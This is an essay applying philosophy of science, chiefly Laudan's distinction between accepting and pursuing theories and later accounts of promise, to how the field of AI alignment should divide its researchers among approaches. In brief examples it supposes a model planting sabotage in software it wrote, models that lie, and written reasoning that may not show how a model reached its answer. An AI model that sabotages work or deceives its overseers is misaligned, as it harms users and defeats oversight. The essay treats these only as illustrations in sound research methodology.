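# Promise or proof: the grounds for concentrating alignment research on one approach

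## What is the difference between accepting an approach and pursuing it?

Philosophers of science distinguish between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Researchers who accept a theory treat it as if it were correct and are ready to build on it, while those who pursue it work to develop or test it, whether or not they believe it. This distinction matters when a field has several rival approaches, too few people to staff them all, and must therefore settle what would justify having most of its researchers work on one. The justification could be evidence that the approach is correct, or it could be a good reason to expect more from further work on it, which may be available much earlier.

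AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems whose work people cannot easily check. An approach, or agenda, is a line of research within the field that has its own assumptions, methods and open problems. Scalable oversight, for instance, uses AI systems to help people judge work that they could not evaluate unaided, while mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from a network's internal activity how it arrives at its answers. Many researchers call the field preparadigmatic, meaning that it does not yet have what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, an achievement that gives a field shared problems, methods and standards. Alignment researchers disagree about which problem is central and what would count as solving it, so a result that looks like progress to people working on one approach can look irrelevant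 to people working on another. They therefore have no agreed standard for deciding on concentration, which means putting a large share of the field's people, money and computing power into one approach.

### The problem of innovation

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers had little to say about how scientists should choose what to work on. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification", which Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, describes as the difference between the actual development of theories and their rational reconstruction. Reichenbach's own version was fairly complicated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* points out. But philosophers came to use the distinction to limit their own work to asking whether the evidence supports new ideas, and left the study of how those ideas arise to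 psychologists and sociologists.

Choosing which half-finished theory to spend the next five years on doesn't fit neatly into either discovery or justification. People make the choice before the evidence is in, as they do in discovery, but they can make it well or badly, and they give each other reasons for it, as they do in justification.

Treating decisions about what to pursue as beyond reason leads to what philosophers call the problem of innovation. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026) takes the standard statement of it from Rachel and Larry Laudan. A new theory will have passed fewer tests than its established rival and been worked out in less detail. If the standards for accepting a theory are demanding, as nearly everyone thinks they should be, it is unclear how anyone could rationally use the new one. But if nobody uses it, it never gets the tests it lacks, and the rival keeps its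 lead regardless of merit. Paul Feyerabend argued more bluntly that demanding a guarantee of performance before the work starts puts the cart before the horse, because only the work can supply the guarantee.

Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists use separate criteria to decide which theory to accept and which to pursue. When they accept a theory, they choose it from a group of rivals and treat it "as if it were true". When they pursue one, they choose to work on it, and it is often "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief" than the alternatives. Laudan's criterion was roughly the number of problems solved for acceptance and the speed of solving them for pursuit. A chemist of the early nineteenth century could therefore judge the theory of elective affinities the better one and still spend every working day on John Dalton's atoms. The affinities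 theory, which held that elements bond more readily with some elements than with others, had a century of support behind it. Atomism had serious difficulties, but it predicted that substances combine in definite ratios, which gave chemists a series of atomic weights to measure.

Some chemists took this attitude to atomism. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, draws on the philosopher Laurie Anne Whitt's account of them. Jöns Jacob Berzelius did extensive work on atomic weights while setting out "to lay open all the difficulties of that hypothesis". Others denied that they accepted atomism as true and called it a "useful ladder".

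The historian Robert Westman objected that, on Laudan's account, the Jesuits who opposed Copernicus come out as more reasonable than the first Copernicans. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, agreed that they probably do, and could not see why that was an objection. In the sixteenth century it was rational to work on the Copernican theory but unreasonable to accept it. The same was true of Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s, although geologists now accept something rather similar. What it is rational to accept depends on the evidence and arguments available at the time, and later success does not change that. So if an alignment approach turns out in ten years to have been right, that will not show that the people who relied on it today had good grounds for doing so.

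The Laudans later offered another explanation of innovation in *Dominance and the disunity of method* (1989), arguing that scientists in one field do not all share the same standards for evaluating theories. Some new theories may well find their first supporters this way. The distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it is still needed, because a scientist with settled standards of belief still has to decide what to work on.

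### What counts as acceptance

Pursuit is easier to define than acceptance. For Nyrup, it is the practical activity of spending time and resources on testing a hypothesis, resolving its conceptual problems, or applying it to new domains. Acceptance is a positive attitude towards the hypothesis, and philosophers disagree about how much it involves. Scientific realists take it to mean believing that the theory is true or nearly true, while others require only that the theory fit what people can observe.

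An engineering field needs another kind of acceptance, which can be called reliance. Nyrup counts it as a form of acceptance when someone regards a model as adequate for a certain purpose and relies on it for that purpose. In this sense, a company that releases an AI system because an oversight method revealed no problems has accepted the method, even if its staff doubt the theory behind it. A team that spends a year trying to break or improve the same method is pursuing it, and can do so without relying on it.

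### Each without the other

If acceptance and pursuit are separate judgements, there should be theories that deserve only acceptance and theories that deserve only pursuit. Ernan McMullin argued in 1976 that there are. A theory's heuristic potential, meaning its capacity to suggest further research, is no guide to how well the evidence supports it. McMullin thought that a theory with more potential may even have less support, because more of it is untested. One of Fischer's examples is Barry Marshall and Robert Warren's proposal that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. It was well worth investigating when most of the research still favoured a rival theory that blamed acid, though doctors were not yet justified in accepting it. Eli Lichtenstein goes further, suggesting that a theory's explanatory weaknesses can attract scientists to it, as the inconsistencies in early Copernican astronomy did. That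 seems right only for theories that also have strengths, since many weak theories have none.

Less attention goes to theories that are accepted but leave little to pursue. "Some of the best-established theories have very little research potential", McMullin wrote, and Thomas Nickles later gave a pair of examples. David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra that studies expressions unchanged by a change of variables, solved a long-standing problem. So did James Watson and Francis Crick's structure of DNA. The two results were equally acceptable, and specialists in each field accepted them. But Hilbert's result ended a research programme, whereas the double helix opened a field by suggesting how genetic material might copy itself.

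As Fischer notes, the question of whether a theory deserves more work arises for accepted theories too. Nickles's pair also illustrates this, whereas Laudan's way of talking suggests that a theory is first pursued and then accepted. An alignment method that worked reliably and held no more surprises would be in the same position as Hilbert's theorem. Developers would use it everywhere, but it would be a poor choice of research topic for most of the field. So proof that an approach is correct is more than one needs to justify further research on it, and taken alone, it may not justify any.

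### Why pursuit is not acceptance with a lower bar

One view is that accepting an approach requires strong evidence, while funding research on it requires only weaker evidence of the same kind. Laudan himself wrote of the "weaker rationality" of pursuit. Fischer grants that this view is partly right, because an analogy with a successful theory can be a decent reason to work on an idea but a weak reason to believe it.

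Setting a lower bar for pursuit than for acceptance does not solve the problem of innovation, though. King (2025) argues in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* that if the two judgements used the same criteria at different thresholds, half-developed models would always lose to established theories. A low enough threshold would let a new model through, but the established theory would still rank first, and in a field without enough people for both, the ranking matters more than the threshold. Defending pursuit therefore requires criteria on which a theory that nobody should yet accept can rank above one that everybody accepts.

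An example from Karl Popper shows how far the two rankings can diverge. He compared the hypothesis that all planets move in circles with the hypothesis that they all move in ellipses. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so the first hypothesis entails the second and is less probable. It is also easier to refute, since any observation that rules out ellipses also rules out circles, and many others rule out only circles. Popper said that scientists should prefer the less probable hypothesis. Nyrup suggests reading this as advice about what to test first. It makes sense read that way, though it sounds perverse as advice about what to believe.

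In one case from physics, plausibility played almost no part in the decision to continue research. In the late 1980s physicists ran extensive tests for a "fifth force", about one per cent as strong as gravity and with a range of about a hundred metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded the hypothesis as refuted, but some of them carried on with the experiments. Allan Franklin, who wrote the history of the episode, found sensible reasons for this. The apparatus was already running, so further measurements cost little. They might reveal some other departure from Newton's law of gravitation at short distances, and they would help the experimenters refine their techniques. One could reply that these physicists had stopped pursuing the fifth force and started pursuing something else. Nyrup allows for that reply, but points out that the only thing in favour of the alternatives was that earlier results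 had not excluded them.

Nyrup concludes that a hypothesis is worth pursuing only if investigating it might teach us something. Investigating a hypothesis that is certain to be true is as pointless as investigating one that is certain to be false.

Philip Kitcher has argued, by contrast, that someone who wants true beliefs should work on the best-supported theory, because work on a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods. On his view, it makes sense to work on the inferior theory only as part of a community in which others work on the better one. Nyrup replies that a reliable test of a false theory yields a truth, namely that the theory is false, and that there may be few new truths left to learn from a well-supported theory. This reply seems decisive for testing. As Nyrup concedes in a footnote, it is weaker when scientists use the methods that come with a doubtful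 theory to settle some other question, because errors in the theory can then affect the answer. Kitcher's objection applies to an alignment researcher who uses an untested interpretability tool to certify a model, but not to one who tests whether the tool reads the model correctly. The first researcher has in any case moved from pursuing the approach to relying on it.

### Worth pursuing for whom, and compared with what?

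The pursuit-worthiness of a line of research is how far it deserves further work, judged before the results are in. People who argue about it often have different questions in mind. *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, by Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, sorts these questions with a single scheme: it is rational for a person or group, Y, to work on something, X, exactly when that work helps to achieve certain goals, Z. X may be a theory, a technology or, as alignment approaches tend to be, a bit of both. For a technology, usefulness and dangers matter more than what it explains. Z may contain only goals of knowledge, or practical goals as well. The paper adds that even when the practical goals are weighty, a responsible practical case for a pursuit also needs an epistemic one, because the importance of a problem does not make every line of work on it worthwhile.

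The timing of an assessment also matters. Fischer distinguishes the value one can expect from a project beforehand from the value it turns out to have. A project's success or failure does not settle whether it was a reasonable bet. Only the expected value can guide a decision, although the record of past work is often the best evidence for estimating it.

The question of whether to pursue an approach can be absolute (is it worth pursuing at all?) or comparative (is it more worth pursuing than another?). Even a clear comparative answer does not settle how to divide a budget. Šešelja and colleagues imagine four theories. The first and third are the most promising, the second is somewhat less so, and the fourth is bad. The third would use up the whole budget, while the first and second are affordable together. The best choice may then be to fund the first and second, even though the third is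 more promising than the second. Anyone who argues for concentrating on one approach because it ranks highest therefore still has to show that this is the best way to divide the budget.

"This approach is worth pursuing" can be a research directive about what a particular person or group should work on, given their skills, equipment and circumstances. It can also be an evaluative stance, a judgement that work on the approach would be good for the field, whoever does it. For example, Fischer, a philosopher, thinks research on climate change is highly worth pursuing but has no obligation to take it up.

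Some good philosophers have gone wrong by confusing acceptance with pursuit. Kuhn held that science needs disagreement about theory choice, because a shared rule would lead everyone to choose the same theory. Alexander Rueger argued similarly. Šešelja and colleagues reply that several theories can be worth pursuing under the same rule, so scientists who agree about all of them can still divide the work. The opposite mistake is also possible. Each newcomer to alignment may have an excellent personal reason to join the largest approach, where the supervisors and jobs are, but it does not follow that the field gains from having most of its people there.

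Laudan also noticed that a scientist can alternate between two research traditions that contradict each other without being confused or dishonest, but cannot consistently accept both. Suppose that one alignment approach assumes that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, and another assumes that it does not. A researcher can work on both approaches, but a developer who has to decide whether to release the model cannot treat both assumptions as correct.

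A field benefits when its researchers are free to pursue approaches they do not accept. Šešelja, in *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit*, borrows Otto Neurath's comparison of scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, and adds that if the ship is about to sink, they will want another one nearby. Even the best theories can fail, and because replacements take years to develop, somebody has to start on them while the accepted theory still looks sound.

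## How did Laudan measure acceptability and promise?

Scientists who start on a replacement before the accepted theory fails have to choose which one to work on, so they need a way to compare a half-built theory with a finished one. Laudan proposed measuring both by their problem-solving effectiveness. He judged whether to accept a theory by how effective it was, and whether to pursue it by how fast its effectiveness was growing.

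Laudan meant this primarily as a description of how scientists have actually decided, and agreed to defend it as advice only for the sake of argument. A field that used it to decide where to assign its researchers would be treating it as advice, so the objections to it as advice matter here.

### Problems and solutions

Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, sets out Laudan's scheme. An empirical problem is something about the world that scientists think needs explaining, such as why heavy bodies fall. It still counts as a problem if they are wrong about the facts. A conceptual problem is a fault in a theory. The theory may contradict itself, be too vague, or fit badly with another theory that scientists have good reason to hold. It also fits badly if it is merely compatible with a neighbouring theory that it ought to support.

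In Laudan's unusual sense of the word, a theory's failure to solve an empirical problem is an "anomaly" only if a rival has solved that problem. A problem that no theory has solved is just unsolved, and doesn't count against any of them. If nearly everyone in a field works on one approach, hardly anyone is left to solve the problems that approach can't, so its failures rarely become anomalies and its score stays higher than it would with active rivals.

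Laudan counted an empirical problem as solved if a theory, together with the starting conditions, entails at least an approximate statement of what needed explaining. The theory need not be true, or even well supported. As Laudan pointed out, scientists readily grant that Ptolemy's astronomy explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, although they think it false. A stricter test would also have made the account circular, because scientists would have to decide whether a theory is acceptable before counting the solved problems they are supposed to base that decision on.

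Laudan gave some problems more weight than others. A problem gains weight if a rival theory has solved it or failed to solve it, if it concerns the basic processes to which scientists hope to reduce the rest, or if it is general enough that solving it would also solve a narrower problem. An anomaly carries more weight the further the theory's prediction is from the measurement, and the longer attempts to resolve it within the theory have failed.

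Effectiveness is then a simple sum:

E = S − A − C

Here S is the combined weight of the empirical problems a theory solves, A is the weight of its anomalies, and C is the weight of its conceptual problems. Laudan offered guidelines for assigning the weights but no numbers.

### From effectiveness to acceptance and pursuit

Laudan applied the measure mainly to research traditions, which are families of theories that share assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it. Evolutionary theory is an example. An alignment approach is more like a tradition than a single theory, since its methods may change every year while its assumptions stay much the same. Researchers can't test a tradition directly, but they can score its latest theories, and the change in that score over some period is the tradition's rate of progress. Laudan distinguished this rate from general progress, which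 is the difference in score between a tradition's oldest and newest versions. A tradition that has improved slowly for a century may have made a lot of general progress at a low rate.

Laudan held that scientists should accept the most effective research tradition, but he wrote that it is "always rational to pursue any research tradition" with a higher rate of progress than its rivals.

Acceptance of this kind is much weaker than proof. Laudan thought we cannot recognise a true theory, or even tell whether we are getting closer to one, and that scientists often accept theories long before the evidence justifies believing them. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want more than an oversight method that solves problems better than its rivals, because the best available method may still not be good enough.

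An invented example shows how the two rules can disagree. Suppose a field has two approaches, A and B, and every problem is worth one point. By January, A has solved 30 problems and B has solved 22, including 20 that both have solved.

| | A in January | A in December | B in January | B in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 30 | 32 | 22 | 24 |
| Anomalies | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Conceptual problems | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
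| Effectiveness | 25 | 27 | 2 | 7 |

A's two anomalies are the problems that only B has solved, and B's ten are those that only A has solved. During the year, A's researchers solve two problems that nobody had solved. B's researchers solve two that only A had solved and clear up three conceptual problems. B still has ten anomalies in December because A's new solutions have given it two more. A's score rises from 25 to 27 and B's from 2 to 7. On Laudan's rules, A is far more acceptable, but B is more worth pursuing because it gained five points to A's two.

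Three of B's five points came from clarifying its own concepts. Laudan counted that as real progress, unlike Popper, who thought science progresses only when theories gain empirical content. *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal* (1988) finds Laudan's treatment of conceptual problems inadequate and argues that empirical research is crucial to resolving them. If that is right, B's researchers may have needed empirical research to earn those three points.

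Fischer suggests that speed matters to someone choosing what to work on because a fast-moving field also tends to produce new questions quickly, so newcomers can expect to find some easy ones. In a tradition that has long been stuck, earlier researchers have probably answered the easy questions already.

### Atoms and affinities

Laudan's example of a theory with a low score and a high rate was Dalton's atomism. Chemists could not weigh an atom, but the theory let them calculate relative atomic weights from quantities they could measure. About eight grams of oxygen combine with one gram of hydrogen to make water. If each particle of water contains one atom of each element, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it contains two atoms of hydrogen and one of oxygen, the oxygen atom weighs sixteen times as much. Dalton assumed that compounds were as simple as possible,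 so he took water to have one atom of each. He was wrong about water, but the assumption let chemists begin the work, and every new compound gave them another ratio to measure.

The study of affinities offered no such routine for drawing conclusions about atoms from reactions. According to *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science*, Claude-Louis Berthollet, himself an atomist, argued near the end of the eighteenth century that chemists could not work out the attractions between atoms from laboratory reactions, because the forces they measured depended on the temperature, state and mass of the substances, and arose from unknown arrangements of large numbers of atoms.

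So Laudan's criterion fits the chemists who worked on atomism without accepting it. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 1990) traces this attitude through much of the nineteenth century.

It is less clear that atomism deserves the credit. Humphry Davy, explaining the award of a Royal Medal to Dalton in 1826, praised the theory for its practical usefulness. According to Merz (1906), Davy also mentioned William Hyde Wollaston's table of equivalents, a list of combining weights that separated the practical part of the doctrine from "the atomical or hypothetical part". A chemist could use the table without thinking about atoms. Atomism's rate of progress was high if the combining weights count as problems it solved, but much lower if they belong to the law of definite proportions. Laudan's definition of a solution doesn't settle this, since the law entails the measured ratios just as atomism does. *Transforming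 Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science* seems to take the stricter view, because it calls the kinetic theory of gases, rather than Dalton's theory, the first atomic theory to gain significant empirical support.

The same doubt can arise in alignment whenever an approach produces a useful tool. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can try to name, might help engineers find faults even if the network does not use those features. The approach behind the tool would then get credit for solutions that do not depend on its assumptions.

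### Does a higher rate justify pursuit?

Under Laudan's rule, a higher rate is sufficient but not necessary to make pursuit rational, so a slower tradition may still be worth pursuing. Some of the standard objections work only if the rule makes a higher rate necessary.

New theories have no record yet, so Fischer objects that Laudan's criterion cannot explain why the first people to work on a theory were right to start. This is the problem of innovation again. Strictly, the rule is not wrong about new theories, because it implies nothing about them. But the gap is serious, because new theories were the main reason for wanting a separate criterion of pursuit. In *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*, von Eckardt (1990) criticised the rule with a dispute in mind over whether it was rational to pursue cognitive science.

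General relativity raises a similar difficulty. According to Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, work on the theory was intensive and fruitful in the years after 1915, stagnated outside the mainstream of physics from about 1925 to 1955, and revived in the mid to late 1950s. If a theory needed a high rate of progress to be worth pursuing, general relativity would not have been worth pursuing for thirty years. Duerr and Fischer think it plainly was worth pursuing, and that a low rate may show only that too few people are working on something. Laudan can agree, because his rule does not require a high rate.

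A high rate of progress is also misleading when approaches have different numbers of researchers, and here the defence fails. Suppose that in one year 50 people working on approach A gained 2 points, and 200 people working on approach B gained 5. B progressed faster, but it had four times as many people. Per researcher, A gained 2/50 = 0.04 points and B gained 5/200 = 0.025, so the ranking for pursuit reverses. If B's speed then attracts more researchers, it will probably progress even faster, and the field will take this as a sign that it chose well. A popular approach could keep its lead this way for years even if it isn't the better use of researchers' time.

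Dividing by the number of researchers is an improvement, but it gives only an average. Someone deciding which approach to work on next needs to know what one more person would add. A's 50 researchers may already be doing all the work that can currently be done on A, while B's 200 may need someone with a skill none of them has.

Whitt (1992), in *Indices of Theory Promise*, denied that a higher rate is even sufficient, and proposed other signs of promise to consider along with the record. There is good reason to agree, even setting aside the number of researchers. People deciding on further work want to know whether a trend will continue, but a rate of progress only describes the past. B's researchers may have just solved the last of the easy problems. Fischer gives an opposite example from particle physics. Since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists have searched for other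 new particles without any conclusive finding. Those who want a new collider costing billions have to explain that record, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because nobody knows whether the trend will continue at energies that present machines cannot reach.

Jacobus van 't Hoff judged the kinetic-molecular theory in this way in the 1880s. Whitt reports that he compared the theory's results to the return on an investment, found that they barely matched the going interest rate of 4 per cent, and concluded that the theory was not worth pursuing. The last prominent opponents of atoms dropped their opposition early in the next century. Van 't Hoff's judgement may have been reasonable given the results to date, but those results were a poor guide to what atomic theories would later produce.

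The choice of period can also change the verdict. Particle physics looks slow over the past decade but highly successful over the past century, and Laudan did not specify which period to use. Suppose that in the invented field, A had 7 points and B had none three years before the January in the table. Over the four years to December, A gained 20 points, or 5 a year, and B gained 7, or 1.75 a year. A therefore gained points faster over the four years, even though B gained them faster in the last one. A laboratory that already favours one approach can choose the period that supports it.

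Even if none of this were true, Laudan's rule would show that working on B is rational without showing that working on A is irrational, so it would be a weak argument for moving people from A to B.

### Who does the counting?

Both rules depend on counting problems, and it is not obvious what counts as one problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* gives the example of the "problem of the planets", which could be one problem or eight. If each tradition divides and weights problems in its own way, which tradition it is rational to choose will depend on whose way of counting is used.

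Koertge (1981), in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, asked whether every theory might solve infinitely many problems. Laudan replied that a theory gets credit only for states of affairs that people have already observed, which are finite in number. This is a good answer about infinity, but Laudan admitted in the same reply that the account still needed unambiguous criteria for telling problems apart and for weighing them. He called it a sketch rather than a fully developed model.

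Critics also thought that Laudan let poor solutions count. Moser objects that a makeshift hypothesis, added only to deal with one awkward result, raises a theory's score as long as it creates no new problems. By that measure, an alignment team that blocked harmful requests one phrasing at a time could report a high rate of progress.

In Koertge's example, a madhouse inmate believes he is Napoleon and wonders why he is. Another inmate explains that the first is the greatest person who ever lived, and that Napoleon was too. This explanation entails that the first inmate is Napoleon. It also pleases him, and the inmates judge explanations by whether they please. Koertge concluded that the two have made progress by Laudan's standards.

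Laudan answered that standards of explanation do change, but that at any given time some are better argued for than others, and scientists should use the best available. This answers the madhouse objection, but it helps less in a young field whose members disagree about which standards are best. Moser adds that the reply fits poorly with the rest of the theory, since Laudan defined rationality in terms of progress and progress in terms of adequate solutions. If scientists need standards of rationality to recognise an adequate solution, the definition is circular.

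### What would a solved problem be in alignment?

Laudan drew no sharp line between science and other kinds of inquiry, and expected his account to apply, with a few qualifications, to every intellectual discipline. *Some Problems About Solving Problems* gave this breadth little weight, remarking that cooks and Zen masters solve problems too. Still, the breadth makes it fair to try the account on alignment, where much of the work is engineering.

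Part of interpretability research fits Laudan's account well. If researchers have an account of how a network does arithmetic, and it entails which sums the network gets wrong, they have solved an empirical problem in Laudan's sense. Getting a model to report its own mistakes is a different sort of task, because the researchers want to produce a behavior and there is nothing yet to explain. One could say that a training method solves this problem if models trained with it report their mistakes under stated conditions, but the result will usually be a frequency, such as 95 mistakes reported out of 100. Laudan's account covered only solutions that follow deductively and had no statistical version, so somebody has to decide whether 95 is enough. It may be enough for a model that drafts letters but not for one that runs a power station.

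Rival approaches also disagree about what needs solving, as rival schools of chemists once did. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, mostly saw no need to explain the weight gained in combustion. Koertge observed that, on Laudan's account, the weight gain was therefore not a problem for their theory. The oxygen theorists had little interest in the essence of metals and did not mind giving up the question, so each side could leave its own failures out of the count.

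Someone working on interpretability may likewise regard a model as a problem until someone knows how it reaches its answers, while someone working on scalable oversight may not mind, provided that people can check the answers. If interpretability researchers have solved ten problems about mechanisms and two about checking, and oversight researchers have solved three about mechanisms and eight about checking, then interpretability leads by 12 to 11 with equal weights, ignoring anomalies. If problems about checking count double, oversight leads by 19 to 14. Both calculations are correct, and further results of the same kind won't bring the two sides to agree.

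Some of Laudan's rules would still help. If an interpretability tool passes a model as safe and an oversight method then catches sabotage in software the model wrote, the interpretability researchers have an anomaly, unless they can argue that finding sabotage was never their job. A way of detecting lies in any model is also worth more than a way of detecting them in one model, whoever judges, because the general solution includes the particular one. Comparisons like these can put some problems in an agreed order, but they do not add up to a total score for each approach.

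Laudan's restriction to what people have already observed causes more trouble. Much alignment research is meant for systems more capable than the people overseeing them, including systems that nobody has built. No approach can yet have solved a problem about those systems in Laudan's sense, so failing to solve one doesn't count as an anomaly for any approach. Researchers can set up substitutes, for example by asking people to judge answers on subjects they know little about, but success then counts as solving the substitute. A field that scored approaches this way would reward work on present models. That would be reasonable if the results carried over to later models, but supporters of different approaches disagree about whether they will. Researchers working on later systems need some reason other than their approach's score to expect their work to succeed.

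## What makes an approach worth pursuing before it has results?

An approach with few results can still have indices of promise, which are present or past features of a theory that give reason to expect more from further work on it. For instance, its assumptions may fit together unusually well, or it may be obvious which experiment to run next. Laudan's rate of progress is another index, and philosophers have proposed many others.

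### Proven and untested fertility

Scientists often praise a theory as fertile, and McMullin pointed out in 1976 that this can mean two things. A theory has proven fertility, as *The Fertility of Theories* (2009) explains, if scientists have successfully modified it over time to explain new data or take account of new theoretical insights. Its untested fertility is the likelihood that it will lead to interesting extensions, solve outstanding problems, unite separate areas of research or open new ones.

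McMullin thought that proven fertility mattered in deciding whether to accept a theory. Philosophers debating whether successful theories are true usually call a theory fertile if it has made successful new predictions. McMullin's kind of fertility is easier to achieve, but according to *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, he claimed that it gives at least as strong a reason to believe a theory.

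Whether a theory is worth pursuing depends on its untested fertility, which Laudan's criterion left out. But Fischer complains that McMullin did not explain what gives a theory this potential or how anyone could detect it. He also thinks McMullin separated the past from the future too sharply. If researchers have repaired a theory five times without making it vaguer, they have some reason to think they could repair it a sixth time.

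### Whitt's indices

The indices Whitt proposed draw on both Laudan and McMullin, as Fischer points out. Two are historical and concern a theory's record, and two are formal and concern what researchers could do with the theory now.

The first historical index, conceptual viability, is how far researchers have improved a theory's concepts by using them. *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal*, an earlier paper by Whitt, lists three ways: refining the concepts, borrowing from theories in other domains, and achieving greater consilience, which means accounting for a wider variety of independent phenomena. The other historical index, empirical fertility, is a record of making a theory's solutions more accurate, solving more problems with it, and extending it to new domains without inventing a special hypothesis for each. The last condition would exclude some of the makeshift solutions that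 Laudan's count included.

These indices don't help with an approach somebody proposed last month, so Whitt also needed the formal ones, analogies and experimental strategies.

An analogy carries relations from a domain scientists know to one they are investigating. Ernest Rutherford, for example, compared the hydrogen atom to the Solar System. The Sun is much heavier than the planets and far from them relative to their size, so Rutherford could predict that small, light objects circle a heavy nucleus at a great distance.

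Whitt set four conditions for a good analogy. Scientists must understand the familiar domain well (specificity) and have a well-established theory of it (validity). The relations in the two domains must match precisely (clarity), as the Sun matches the nucleus and the planets match the electrons. Some of the similarities must also still be unknown (open-endedness), so an analogy is no longer a sign of promise once researchers have worked through everything it suggests.

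Suppose an alignment approach compares overseeing a powerful AI system to auditing a company. Accountants understand audits well, but the match between auditing and AI oversight is less precise. An auditor can compare a company's books with records kept by its bank and customers, and an employee may report fraud. It is unclear what would correspond to the bank or the employee for a neural network. Any vague analogy is open-ended, so this one's open-endedness is little reason to pursue the approach unless the comparison is also clear.

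An experimental strategy is a way of testing a theory. It usually needs extra assumptions, such as Dalton's assumption that compounds are as simple as possible. Whitt thought a strategy was more promising if varied evidence supported it. She also thought a theory became more promising when scientists could apply a powerful new instrument or procedure to its problems. Fischer finds this part of her account underdeveloped because she does not explain what makes an instrument powerful.

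### Continental drift and potential coherence

A list of indices doesn't explain why someone who wants knowledge should care about them. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer addressed this in 2014 by adapting Laurence BonJour's theory that coherence is what justifies our beliefs. A coherent system is consistent, has many inferential links between its parts, and explains a lot. As Fischer reads them, they judge whether a theory is acceptable by how coherent it is now, and whether it is worth pursuing by how coherent it could become. They compare a new theory to a painter's sketch, which cannot compete with finished paintings but may already be good enough to suggest that the painting made from it will.

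Šešelja and Erik Weber applied these criteria to continental drift. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. This one claim could explain both why similar fossils turn up on distant continents and why the coastlines of those continents have similar structures. The theory also had links to physics and seismology.

Wegener's theory of continental drift lacked a force strong enough to move a continent. He had considered the gravitational pull of the Sun and Moon but realised it was too weak. In 1929 he wrote, "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared" (quoted in NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*).

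Because promising theories often have gaps like this, Šešelja and Straßer added another criterion, programmatic character. A theory has programmatic character if its ideas and methods let researchers continue despite its problems and work systematically towards solving them. Geologists could go on comparing fossils and coastlines without knowing what force moved the continents, while others looked for it. In the early 1930s the Dutch geologist Felix Vening Meinesz concluded that convection currents must develop inside the earth, which suggested a possible source of that force.

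Pellegrini (2019) summarises the usual account, in which most geologists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift until the 1960s, when evidence from the magnetism of ancient rocks convinced them. But Fano and Macchia point out in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties* that the modern theory, plate tectonics, is quite different from Wegener's. His theory was still worth working on. Similarly, an alignment approach could deserve further work even if the methods it eventually produces have little in common with its present ones.

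Fischer points out that programmatic character has no counterpart in BonJour's theory, so coherence may not explain why that criterion matters. Fischer also says the criteria may conflict, because the more tightly a theory's central claims fit together, the less room researchers have to change one of them.

### Supersymmetry and self-reinforcing coherence

Two ideas can also fit each other well when neither has much other support. Fischer gives an example from particle physics. The Standard Model, the best current theory of matter, agrees with the measured mass of the Higgs boson only if some of its parameters are very finely tuned. Many physicists thought this needed a deeper explanation because they relied on naturalness, roughly the principle that a fundamental theory should not need such tuning. Supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the Standard Model that gives every known particle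 a partner, could explain why the model seems to violate this principle.

Naturalness is therefore consistent with supersymmetry and points towards it, and supersymmetry explains an apparent exception to naturalness. The two do well by the standard of potential coherence, and their supporters took the fit as a further reason to pursue supersymmetry. Critics worried that a principle with shaky foundations and a theory that experiments kept failing to confirm were reinforcing each other.

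Naturalness had also led physicists to expect new particles at energies fairly close to that of the Higgs boson, but so far they have found none. King reports that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have ruled out supersymmetric partners of the top quark with masses up to about eight times that of the Higgs boson, and that physicists are now suspicious of naturalness arguments.

Looking for the particles may still have been reasonable, since the theory was testable and the searches ruled out many versions of it. But the fit between two doubtful ideas was a poor reason to expect success. Wegener's theory had stronger support because it connected fossils and coastlines that geologists could examine without assuming that continents move.

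The same thing could happen in alignment. Suppose researchers assume that AI systems think in concepts people would recognise, and build a tool that sorts a system's internal activity into such concepts. The assumption gives them a reason to trust the tool, and the tool's output then seems to confirm the assumption, even though the tool would sort activity into such concepts if the assumption were false. A better check would be to alter the activity that the tool labels as a given concept and see whether the system's answers change as they should if the label is correct.

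### Reasons that are not evidence

There is another explanation, besides coherence, for why indices of promise matter to people who want knowledge. Fleisher (2022) argues in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* that they are inquisitive reasons, which favour doing something because it is likely to promote successful inquiry. Evidence for a theory makes the theory more probable, but an inquisitive reason to work on it need not.

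Testability is a strong reason to work on a theory, even though it hardly raises the probability that the theory is true, since most testable theories are false. As Nyrup replied to Kitcher, researchers learn something even from a test that refutes the theory. A good analogy is also useful because it suggests new tests. Fischer thinks programmatic character is valuable for the same reason, because it helps researchers find out whether a theory is true even though it is no evidence for the theory.

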